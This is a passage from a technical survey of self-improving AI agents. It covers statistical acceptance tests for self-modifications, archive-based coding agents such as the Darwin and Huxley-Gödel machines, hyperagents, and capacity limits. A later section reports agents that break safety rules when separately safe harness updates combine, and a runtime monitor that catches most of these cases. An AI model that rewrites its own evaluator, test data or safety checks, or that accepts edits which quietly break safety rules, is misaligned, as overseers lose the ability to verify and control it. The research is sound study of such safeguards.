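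*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The theorem and results here come from the paper's substantial revision of September 2026.

Let $s_k$ be the incumbent and $c_k$ the candidate in the $k$-th test, and let $J$ be the expected score on a fixed range of tasks. An acceptance is false if $J(c_k)\le J(s_k)$. Before seeing the test data, the system sets a level $\alpha_k$. The theorem makes two assumptions:

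- Whatever happened before the test, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$.
- The levels add up to at most $\delta$ on every possible run.

The proof has two steps.

1. The probability that test $k$ produces a false acceptance is at most the expected value of $\alpha_k$, by the first assumption.
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The probability of any false acceptance in the whole run is therefore at most the expected value of $\sum_k\alpha_k$, which is at most $\delta$.

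The tests don't have to be independent. The system may use everything it has learned to choose the next candidate, but it must fix that candidate before drawing the test data. If $J$ stays the same and only accepted updates change the system, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected score never falls.

A run of unknown length needs levels that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. One choice is

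$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\Big(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\Big),$$

which telescopes to a total of $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, the first test runs at 2.5%, the second at 0.83% and the tenth at 0.045%. A failed test uses up its share too.

Candidates must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the budget has been used. Wu and colleagues therefore allow self-modification only in the rest of the system. A change to the verifier needs a separate argument, whereas Schmidhuber's machine could in principle rewrite its own proof checker.

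### Tests that allow early looks

The first assumption fails if a developer keeps checking the data and stops as soon as the result is favourable. An ordinary 5% test is valid when run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the developer repeats it after every new observation with no limit, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent will eventually pass.

An anytime-valid test stays valid however often one looks. The version that Wu and colleagues use works like a series of bets. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same fresh task, and $X_i$ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, between −1 and 1. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and each time bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate:

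$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i).$$

The candidate passes if the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $1/\alpha_k$, and let $p$ be the probability that this happens. The expected wealth is then at least $p/\alpha_k$, so $p$ cannot exceed $\alpha_k$ (Ville's inequality).

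With $\lambda=0.2$, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. At the 5% level the wealth must reach 20, which takes 17 straight wins. At the tenth test's level it must reach 2,200, which takes 43. A win and a loss together multiply the wealth by 0.96, so the candidate has to win clearly more often than it loses. Without ties, wealth tends to grow only when the true gain is above about 0.10. Spreading the initial wealth over several betting fractions lets it grow at smaller gains but leaves less on the best fraction.

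### What the budget achieved in experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a problem where they could calculate every true gain. A program computes 36 integrals numerically, using one of seven settings that divide the range into 8 to 64 intervals. Its score is the share of integrals it gets right to within 0.001. It starts with 16 intervals, and each of 40 rounds proposes a move to a nearby setting. The screening rule accepts any candidate that does better than the current setting on eight sampled tasks. The other rules apply this screen first, then require the candidate to pass an anytime-valid test on up to 1,024 samples. They ran each rule 2,000 times.

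| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Test with an error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The full rule eliminated the observed false acceptances, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening and its final score was only 1.8 points higher. Under screening, every run with a false acceptance had at least one that was harmful, but later proposals could reverse the damage. The difference in final score could be much larger in a system where harmful updates are permanent.

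Testing each candidate at 5% worked as well as using the error budget and used fewer resources, so the budget itself made no visible difference here. When Wu and colleagues required an accuracy of 0.0001 instead, even screening produced no false acceptances, and all the rules that allowed updates led to the same final score.

In a second set of simulations, candidates could be useful, useless or harmful. Testing each at 5% led to a false acceptance in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, and the error budget reduced this to 0.2% or less. Both rates are far below 87%, although there were again forty rounds. Only 30% of the candidates were useless, and fewer than a third of these passed the initial screening. About four useless candidates per run therefore reached the full test, and each had roughly a 1% chance of passing it, not 5%.

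Almost all of the reduction came from updates with no effect on the score. With separate 5% tests, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful update. The error budget also blocked useful updates. It reduced the average number of useful updates accepted from 5.4 to 5.0 when the largest available gain was 0.25, and from 1.3 to 0.3 when the largest gain was 0.10. In the 0.10 setting, it also cut the total improvement to about a quarter, so it clearly did more harm than good there.

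A third experiment used an image classifier trained on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. The system made two proposals, each to continue training with a lower learning rate. In the first test, out of 25,000 draws, only the candidate was right on 3,941 and only the incumbent was right on 954, so the system accepted the candidate. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had scored 0.43 points higher during development, but it had 401 wins and 405 losses in the test, so the system kept the incumbent. A single 5% test would have led to the same two decisions. The certificate covers only the trained model, not the learning rate, since another run with the same rate might turn out differently.

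The test drew images at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool of about 50,000, so its conclusions about accuracy on the pool remain valid even when images recur. After many rounds of feedback, a system could still learn the pool's peculiarities and improve on those images without improving on others.

### The price of a small gain

A simpler test fixes the number of paired trials $n$ in advance and accepts if the average gain exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)/n}$. It detects a true gain of $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

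$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\Big)^2.$$

The table gives the number of trials for a detection probability of 90%, with a budget of 0.05 shared as above.

| Test | Level | Trials for a gain of 0.02 | Trials for a gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test, no budget | 5% | 53,000 | 211,000 |
| First | 2.5% | 59,000 | 236,000 |
| Tenth | 0.045% | 92,000 | 368,000 |
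| Hundredth | 0.0005% | 126,000 | 503,000 |

The number of samples a test requires depends more on the size of the gain it has to detect than on how many tests came before it. The hundredth test requires about a third more samples than the tenth, while halving the gain quadruples the number required.

These numbers of trials are sufficient for this test, but a better test may need far fewer. Suppose each answer is scored right or wrong, and the two versions differ on 20% of tasks. By a normal approximation, a test that counts wins and losses needs about 4,300 trials at the 5% level and 10,600 at the tenth test's level. But no test can avoid the problem entirely. Wu and colleagues calculate that the best possible test with at most 512 trials, none of them ties, detects a gain of 0.10 73% of the time at the 5% level but only 15% at the tenth test's level. Their own test detects it 29% and 5%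 of the time, respectively.

Too little data is also why several gains from the 2025 version no longer count as certified. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 25 paired training runs showed an average gain of 2.35 points, but the fixed-sample test at a 5% level requires 49 points with that many runs. The original figure labelled the updates as accepted even though their lower confidence bounds were negative. The same is true of a simulated landing task. On the related CIFAR-100, the earlier gain of 5.5 points came from a different baseline, and 30 matched pairs give a gain of 1.5 points. A run of 40 proposals on ImageNet, with two accepted updates, now counts only as exploratory evidence. These updates may still have been improvements, but the data didn't establish that.

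### When acceptances must stop

With an error budget and a fixed amount of data per test, accepting any update can become impossible. Suppose each test consists of ten trials, which the candidate either wins or loses. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent wins all ten with probability 1/1,024. With the levels above, the seventh test has level $0.05/56=1/1{,}120$, so from then on even ten wins out of ten are not enough evidence to accept a candidate.

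Wu and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose no set of test results is ever more than $C$ times as likely with the actual candidate as with a useless one. If a useless candidate passes test $k$ with probability at most $\alpha_k$, the actual candidate passes with probability at most $C\alpha_k$. Adding up all tests gives

$$\mathbb E[\text{number of acceptances}]\le C\sum_k\alpha_k\le C\delta,$$

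so with probability one the system accepts only finitely many updates, however good its proposals are.

For tests of at most $N$ wins and losses, $C$ is $2^N$. With $N=10$, the bound is 51 acceptances. With $N=512$, it is astronomically large, and a perfect result would be enough to pass any of roughly the first $10^{76}$ tests. The theorem shows that acceptances eventually stop, but usually not when. In practice, weak candidates stop passing much sooner.

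A system can escape this limit by using more data in later tests. To detect gains of a fixed size, the sample only has to grow like the logarithm of $k$. But if the score has a maximum, gains must eventually shrink, and smaller gains take much more data to detect. Starting a new budget would make updates easier to accept again, but the original guarantee for the whole run would no longer hold.

### A ceiling below perfect performance

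Cai and colleagues examine how the acceptance rule itself can stop progress when an agent rewrites its harness. Such agents usually look at their failures and propose a remedy, which may break something that used to work. The theory therefore separates the two effects. Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate, $L$ the candidate's gain on failed tasks as a contribution to the overall score, and $D$ the average size of the change on tasks where the incumbent succeeded. Then

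$$J(c)-J(s)\ge L-(1-Z)D.$$

Their first rule sets a minimum $\tau$ for the estimated $L$ and a maximum $d$ for the estimated $D$. It subtracts an allowance for estimation error from $\tau-(1-Z)d$ and accepts the update only if the result, the certified gain, is positive. Three updates with certified gains of 0.03 each therefore guarantee a total improvement of at least 0.09, except with the probability that the error budget allows.

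If the tasks change, the guarantee falls by the total change, measured in total variation distance. A shift of 0.02 at each of ten steps subtracts 0.2, which would more than cancel the 0.09. When users bring different tasks because the agent has changed, as in performative prediction, the developer needs a bound on that effect before deployment.

The rule also stops accepting updates once an agent performs well enough. Suppose each task is either passed or failed, and the rule allows $d=0.1$. An agent with a success rate of 92% can gain at most 0.08 from its failed tasks, but the rule requires a gain of more than $0.92\times0.1=0.092$ to cover the largest loss that it allows elsewhere. The rule therefore rejects every candidate, including one that fixes half of the failures and breaks nothing. Even with perfect measurements, it accepts no updates once the success rate reaches about 91%, and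 measurement error lowers this threshold.

A second rule measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst case. If the measurements are precise enough, it can accept the candidate that fixes half of the failures, so the ceiling in this case came from the first rule rather than from the agent.

Even better rules need more runs as $J(s)$ approaches 1. Let $u=1-J(s)$ be the remaining gap. Cai and colleagues prove that for a fixed failure rate, any reliable rule needs at least $Z/(10u)$ expected runs of the candidate in some cases. For $Z=0.2$ and $u=0.001$, this is only 20 runs, so the bound is more informative about how the number of runs grows than about how many are actually needed. Their own sufficient design uses many more runs. Halving the gap quadruples both the number of tasks and the number of runs per task, so the total number of runs grows sixteenfold.

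In the coding experiment, most of the stalling came from a lack of evidence. The method that met the improvement target most often would produce at least one suitable candidate in about 86% of groups of four if candidates were independent, but the rule accepted an update in only 2 of 24 groups. One rejected candidate from another method had an estimated gain of 0.146 on failed tasks, but its lower confidence bound was 0.038, below the target of 0.05. Fresh runs later supported an overall gain of at least 0.056 on a separate set of tasks.

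### A good update with nothing after it

Accurate tests also don't ensure that any later update will be worth accepting. Cai and colleagues construct two cases with four equally common tasks. The initial agent solves one task. Its first modification solves a second and still solves the first, so the score rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and any sensible rule accepts it.

In the first case, the new agent's next modification solves a third task. In the second case, every modification it generates leaves its performance unchanged, so it stays at 0.5 forever. The developer could observe no difference between the two cases up to and including the first update. Therefore, no test of the first update, however large, can guarantee a second improvement.

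A developer could try to measure an agent's ability to produce good successors, but that requires generating and testing further candidates. It also requires a criterion other than $J$, which measures only how well the current version does its tasks.

### When the agent makes its own test data

Wu and colleagues' theorem lets the system choose its own candidates, but it assumes that the test tasks come from a known, fixed source. In SEA, a system published in July 2026, Sengupta tries to use the same kind of gate when an accepted edit can change the distribution of later test tasks.

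SEA's controller for harness edits runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks with matched random seeds. It computes an anytime-valid lower bound on the gain and subtracts a correction for the shift the edit may cause. The correction is a sensitivity constant times the distance between the two versions' reward distributions. If the incumbent's results appear to drift, the controller lowers the bound further.

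Sengupta leaves open whether the limit on false acceptances survives when the agent proposes its own edits and those edits shift the data. The self-proposed edits seem less worrying, because the union bound still applies to them if the test data are fresh and representative. The shift in the data is harder to handle, because the correction requires a known limit on the agent's influence, and the method for detecting drift comes from work on changes that the agent doesn't cause.

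Bio-creep remains possible even without statistical errors, because the controller can accept an edit whose corrected lower bound is below zero, within a small tolerance. Each accepted edit may therefore make the system slightly worse. A tolerance of zero would avoid this, but the controller would reject more edits, and Sengupta acknowledges that it may already reject edits indefinitely.

SEA also has the language model write tests for a software bug from its description alone, and keeps only the tests that the unrepaired code fails. This removes tests that pass despite the bug, but a remaining test can still fail for a reason unrelated to the bug. Sengupta uses these tests to guide the search for a repair and reserves separate, hidden tests for the final score.

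On 52 software problems, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one base model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs. Sengupta left the statistical gate on harness edits out of the live coding runs to save time, so these results are not evidence for the gate.

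## AI agents that rewrite their own code

The best-known coding agents that rewrite themselves generate many versions, score each one on a benchmark and keep every version that still works. They use neither proofs nor the error limits of the previous section. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improving agents into those that update their language model and those that update the harness (also called the scaffold) around it. Harness updates are usually faster and easier to reverse. The coding agents below change only the harness.

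### An archive in place of an acceptance rule

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark tests. The system starts with one simple agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
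2. From the logs of the parent's benchmark runs, the system works out one feature to add.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more tasks, up to 200 for the strongest agents.

A child agent doesn't have to outperform its parent to enter the archive, so there is no guarantee that each step is an improvement. But a bad child does little damage, because it doesn't replace any existing agent.

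After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

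The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent didn't improve steadily. At iterations 4 and 56, the new agent in this line scored lower than its parent. A rule that accepted only children who outscored their parents would have rejected both, cutting off the line that led to the best agent. These dips may partly be noise, since a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of five or six percentage points. Stronger evidence comes from the comparison with a version that had no archive and always modified its latest working agent. In that version, a poor modification made later improvements harder.

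### What a best-so-far curve leaves out

Progress plots for such systems usually show the best score found so far. If $S_k$ is the score of the $k$-th agent, the curve is

$$M_k=\max(S_0,S_1,\dots,S_k)\ge M_{k-1},$$

so it can't fall, whatever the edits do. Suppose nine out of ten edits lower the score by 2 points, the tenth raises it by 4, and the system always modifies its best agent. After 80 edits the best score has risen from 20 to 52. Yet 90% of the edits did harm, and the average edit lowered the score by 1.4 points.

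The curve can also rise by luck. Suppose none of 80 edits has any effect, and every agent solves each of 60 tasks with 20% probability. The best of the 80 scores will then average about 33%. Luck can't explain a score of 50% on 200 tasks, but it can inflate the best agent's score. In the Polyglot experiment, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that guided the search and 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. The best agent's gain was therefore nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark.

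Measuring the effect of a typical edit requires comparing each child agent's score with its parent's. The average score of all agents in the archive doesn't show this effect, because high-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, which raises the average even if most edits lower scores.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that a better coding agent is also better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) question this assumption, because a high-scoring agent may have children that fail to improve, while a weaker one may have descendants that eventually score much higher. They therefore judge an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

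Let $\mathcal T$ be the current tree of agents, $a$ the agent to modify next, $\pi$ the search policy and $\mathcal T_B$ the tree when the budget runs out. Clade-metaproductivity is

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal T,a)=\mathbb E\Big[U\Big(\arg\max_{a'\in C(\mathcal T_B,a)}\mathrm{Score}_\pi(a')\Big)\Big],$$

where $C(\mathcal T_B,a)$ is the clade of $a$ in the final tree, $\mathrm{Score}_\pi$ is the measure by which the policy picks its final agent, and $U$ is the true success rate. If the policy could see true success rates, this would be the expected success rate of the best agent in the clade at the end of the search.

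Nobody can observe this number during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all test results in the clade so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed in the clade of }a}{\text{tests taken in the clade of }a}.$$

Suppose agent A passed 4 of 10 tests, and its two children passed 2 of 10 and 26 of 40. Agent B passed 10 of 20, and its only child passed 18 of 40. B's own score is higher, at 50% against 40%. But A's clade (A and its children) passed 32 of 60 tests, or 53%, while B's passed 28 of 60, or 47%, so the machine would tend to modify A.

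The definition uses the best agent in the clade, but the estimate is an average over its agents. To bring the estimate closer to the definition, the machine runs more tests on agents that are doing well, which increases their weight in the average. For an agent without descendants, the estimate is just its own benchmark score, so it adds no information about a new agent beyond that score.

The machine draws a random value for each agent from a distribution based on the clade's passes and failures, then modifies the agent with the highest draw, so it doesn't always pick the agent with the highest estimate. The draws become less random as the budget runs out. At each step, the machine either creates an agent or tests an existing one, and it keeps the number of agents near $N^{0.6}$ after $N$ tests. After 800 tests, there are about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 tests each.

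### What Theorem 1 covers

According to Theorem 1 in the paper, an oracle for clade-metaproductivity is enough to implement the Gödel machine. The proof uses a simplified version of that machine.

1. The machine sees a parent, a child and the remaining budget. It keeps one of the two as the next parent, which then produces a new child and uses up one unit of the budget.
2. When the budget runs out, the machine returns either the last parent or the last child.
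3. Both of these are in the clade of whichever agent the machine kept at any earlier step, because it can never go back to an agent outside that clade.
4. The clade-metaproductivity of an agent is therefore the expected final result of keeping it. The machine makes the best choice by keeping the agent with the higher value, or the parent if they are equal.

For example, suppose the parent scores 40 and would lead to an average final score of 45, while the child scores 38 and would lead to 55. The machine keeps the child, even though this update lowers the current score.

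The theorem assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that earlier tests don't affect later ones, that proofs use none of the budget and that every self-modification uses one unit of it. The proof also assumes that the budget is finite and known, and that the machine has access to the true utility of every agent. The simplified problem is much easier than the one Schmidhuber's original machine faces, because that machine has only one life and its search uses up resources.

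Under these assumptions, the theorem nearly restates the definition, since a system with an oracle for the outcome of each choice can choose well. The theorem gives no error bound for the estimate that the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses in practice. The first assumption also means that bad intermediate versions carry no penalty, so the theorem doesn't help a developer who deploys each new version immediately.

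### How well the estimate predicts

Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared their machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent that always modifies its best version so far. After each search, they measured an agent's true potential by the score of its best descendant, and calculated how strongly each method's selection criterion correlated with that score. The two older methods use the agent's own score as the criterion. The weighted figures count predictions more heavily when they are based on more tests.

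| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 0.274 to 0.444 means that an agent's own score explains between 8% and 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. To avoid circularity, the researchers excluded the agent's own tests and the entire branch containing the best descendant from the clade estimate. The estimate therefore shows how well an agent's other branches predict its best one.

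The comparison still somewhat favours the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Each method's correlation comes from the tree that method grew, so the three rows describe different agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also creates more children in clades with high averages, which gives those clades more chances of a lucky high score. Without weighting, its advantage on SWE-bench is small.

All three methods started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. The table shows the success rate of the agent each method finally chose and the processor time the search used.

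| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Failed after 360 tests | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On 60 tasks, the difference between 53.3% and 56.7% is two tasks, so the ranking of the final agents is uncertain. The time savings are much larger, but they come partly from running tests and modifications in parallel, which has little to do with clades.

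A longer run used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. The gain was smaller on 207 non-overlapping tasks from a related benchmark, from 34.8% to 40.1%. The human-designed SWE-agent, using the same language model, solved 39.6% of those 207 tasks, one fewer than the self-modifying agent.

### Improving the procedure that makes improvements

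In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure decides what the agent should improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable as well. A hyperagent is a single program with a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself.

To measure how well a meta agent improves task agents, researchers freeze it and let it produce up to $k$ new ones. They choose the best new agent on separate validation data and measure its gain in test score over the starting agent. Cai and colleagues constructed two cases which show that an ordinary benchmark score can't measure this ability.

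The researchers first ran hyperagents on two tasks, predicting whether conferences accepted papers and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. They then moved the resulting agents to grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, where they ran a frozen meta agent for 50 iterations. The figures are medians of five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What they carried over | Gain in test score | 95% interval |
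|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier jobs, the meta agents had written code to track scores across versions and store notes on what had worked. According to one note, accuracy at paper review had dropped from 61% to 52% over two generations because an over-correction in the generation between led the agent to accept 94% of papers. The median test score on paper review reached 0.71 with the archive, but stayed at 0 in a version of the system without one, where each new agent replaced the last even if it was worse.

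The gains in the table look larger than they are, because the starting agent scored 0 only for failing to give its answers in the required format. Among other things, the transferred meta agents fixed this problem, which the original meta agent failed to do in most runs. The advantage also shrank with time. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 iterations, runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and runs from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Better meta agents therefore speed up early progress, but there is little evidence that they raise the final score.

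In these experiments the tasks, the evaluation and the choice of parents stayed fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

### When useful edits make learning impossible

An agent can lose the ability to learn from its evaluation even if that evaluation stays fixed. Wang, Dorchen and Jin study agents that make an edit whenever they can prove that it immediately raises their utility. They show that a series of such edits can leave the agent unable to generalise from data.

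The result depends on capacity, which they measure by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of examples that the classifiers in a set can label in every possible way. A set that can match any labels on 1,000 examples will fit 1,000 random labels perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything. The problem stays learnable, whatever the data distribution, if and only if

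$$\mathrm{VC}\Big(\bigcup_{H\ \text{reachable}}H\Big)<\infty,$$

where each $H$ is a set of classifiers that the agent could come to use through edits that its utility function favours.

If the union of the hypothesis classes the system can reach has a finite VC dimension $K$, then with $m$ examples the training error of every reachable classifier is within about $\sqrt{K/m}$ of its true error. If the dimension is infinite, then for any $m$ there is a set of $2m$ points that the reachable classifiers can label in every possible way. When these points are labeled at random, a learner that sees $m$ examples drawn from them can only guess the labels of the rest. At least half of the points are unseen, so its error is at least 25% on average, even though some reachable classifier makes no mistakes.

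The first version of the paper required only a common limit on the VC dimensions of the individual sets, an error that the revised version corrects. A set containing a single classifier has VC dimension 0, but an agent that can move freely between such sets can still fit any data.

Edits that look harmless can let a learner's capacity grow without limit. Suppose a learner classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree $d$ have a VC dimension of $d+1$. Each edit raises the degree by one, and the utility function rewards a good fit to the data plus a small bonus for capacity. A higher degree never makes the best fit worse and always increases the bonus, so the agent accepts every edit. For any amount of data, the agent eventually has enough capacity to fit pure noise.

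The proof that agents destroy their own learnability relies on this capacity bonus, because without it an agent that already fits its data perfectly has no reason to make further edits. The if-and-only-if condition does not depend on the bonus, but it covers only what the agent could reach, not whether it will.

Limited memory is a risk in addition to capacity. The class of single cut-offs on the whole numbers has a VC dimension of 1, and an ordinary computer can learn it easily. If an edit moves the learner to hardware with a fixed number of memory states, the learner can store only that many different cut-offs and can no longer learn the task in general.

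### Two gates

Their acceptance rule adds a limit on capacity to the usual validation test. Before looking at the validation data, the designer fixes a family of classifiers with VC dimension at most $K$. The agent accepts a candidate only if its whole set of classifiers lies in this family and

$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau),$$

where $\hat R_V$ is the error on the validation data and $\tau$ is the improvement the designer wants. The allowance $\varepsilon_V$ is large enough that, with high probability, the validation error of every classifier in the family is within $\varepsilon_V$ of its true error $R$. Then

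$$R(h_{\text{new}})\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})+\varepsilon_V\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-\varepsilon_V-\tau\le R(h_{\text{old}})-\tau.$$

Because one event covers the whole family, the designer can reuse the same validation data for any number of edits without dividing an error budget among them. However, the allowance is large, of order $\sqrt{(K+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$ for $n$ validation examples and error probability $\delta$. With a constant of 1, $K=100$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 0.10, so a candidate would have to cut the measured error by more than 20 percentage points.

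Agents that edit their own code can easily meet the finite-capacity condition, but the resulting guarantee is nearly useless. A harness limited to one megabyte allows about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ programs. The VC dimension of a finite set is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, here about 8 million, so the agent remains learnable in theory. But an allowance of 0.05 would require more than three billion validation examples, and the coding agents above had between 50 and 500 tasks.

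The worst case is also a poor guide to what usually happens, since large neural networks can fit random labels and still generalise well on real data. The first version of the paper argued that for agents that keep adding capacity, the risk builds up until this tendency to generalise can no longer protect them. The revised version claims only that these agents lose any guarantee that holds for all distributions. In the first version's small simulations, an agent without a capacity limit ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent with both gates. The revision has no experiments, so only the proofs now support using the two gates.

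### Safe apart, unsafe together

Edits that are harmless alone can also be unsafe together. In an example from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one update to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised users. Another update adds a bank account to the agent's memory, and an existing rule gives the group access to stored accounts. Together, the two updates give Bob access to the account.

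To find real cases, they let existing methods evolve the memory, prompts, skills and tools of an agent based on the language model Qwen3-32B, with no attacker involved. They then took pairs of updates to different components and ran the agent on the same request with neither update, with each one alone and with both. A pair was eligible if the original agent was safe and each update alone was safe and preserved the agent's usefulness. An eligible pair counted as a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates. They repeated the test with groups of three updates, where every smaller combination had to be acceptable.

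| Benchmark | Failures among eligible pairs | Failures among eligible groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

An agent that broke the rules at random in 10% of runs would also appear to fail in about 10% of the eligible pairs. The researchers therefore examined the agent's actions, including its tool calls, for evidence that the violation came from the combination. The rates depend heavily on task selection and don't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use.

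The 18 groups of three are the most troubling result, because testing every pair would have missed them. Testing all combinations soon becomes impractical. With three components and ten stored versions of each, there are 1,300 ways to combine two or three versions from different components, and one more version of any component adds another 120.

An acceptance rule that tests each candidate on top of the current harness avoids part of the problem because the earlier updates are already in place. But the test detects an interaction only if one of its tasks triggers it. If one task in 1,000 triggers the interaction, a 500-task test misses it 61% of the time. In the experiment, re-evaluating the whole harness after each update still left 6 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo.

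Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose a monitor that checks actions while the agent runs. It keeps a list of combinations that might interact, and checks an action before it takes effect if all parts of a listed combination are involved. A language model helps to compile the list. With the monitor, 2 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo remained, none of the 2 on Agent-SafetyBench and 1 of the 19 on Agent Security Bench. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. It can still miss an interaction that isn't on its list.

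### Evolution or extra attempts

A higher score after many edits doesn't prove that the edits were the best use of the computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements included making several attempts at each task and having a model choose among them. If an agent solves a task in 40% of attempts, three independent attempts include at least one success 78% of the time. A fair comparison would give the original agent the same number of attempts and the same selection method.

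Zhou (2026) reports in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* that the 2026 paper *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution* found that automatic harness evolution may do no better than simple ways of spending more computation on each task, and that evolved harnesses can severely overfit the tasks used to develop them.

The answer also depends on how many tasks the agent is used for after the search. Evolution uses a lot of compute once, whereas extra attempts use compute on every task. If a search uses 8,000 test runs and the developer then uses the agent on 100 tasks, the same compute would have allowed 80 extra attempts at each task. With 800,000 tasks, it would have allowed one extra attempt per hundred tasks, and even a small lasting improvement would be worth more.

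Zhou tests a frozen model that rewrites its own harness for playing text-based games. The model may reason at length while rewriting, but not while playing. In four environments, progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points over the initial harness, on the same tasks that guided the rewriting. In two simpler sets of puzzles, the best scores on unseen tasks were 98% and 100%. In NetHack, which was too hard for the model, rewriting the harness brought no improvement. Because the model also had to play without lengthy reasoning when using the initial harness, the gains don't show whether rewriting the harness works better than letting the original agent think longer or try again.
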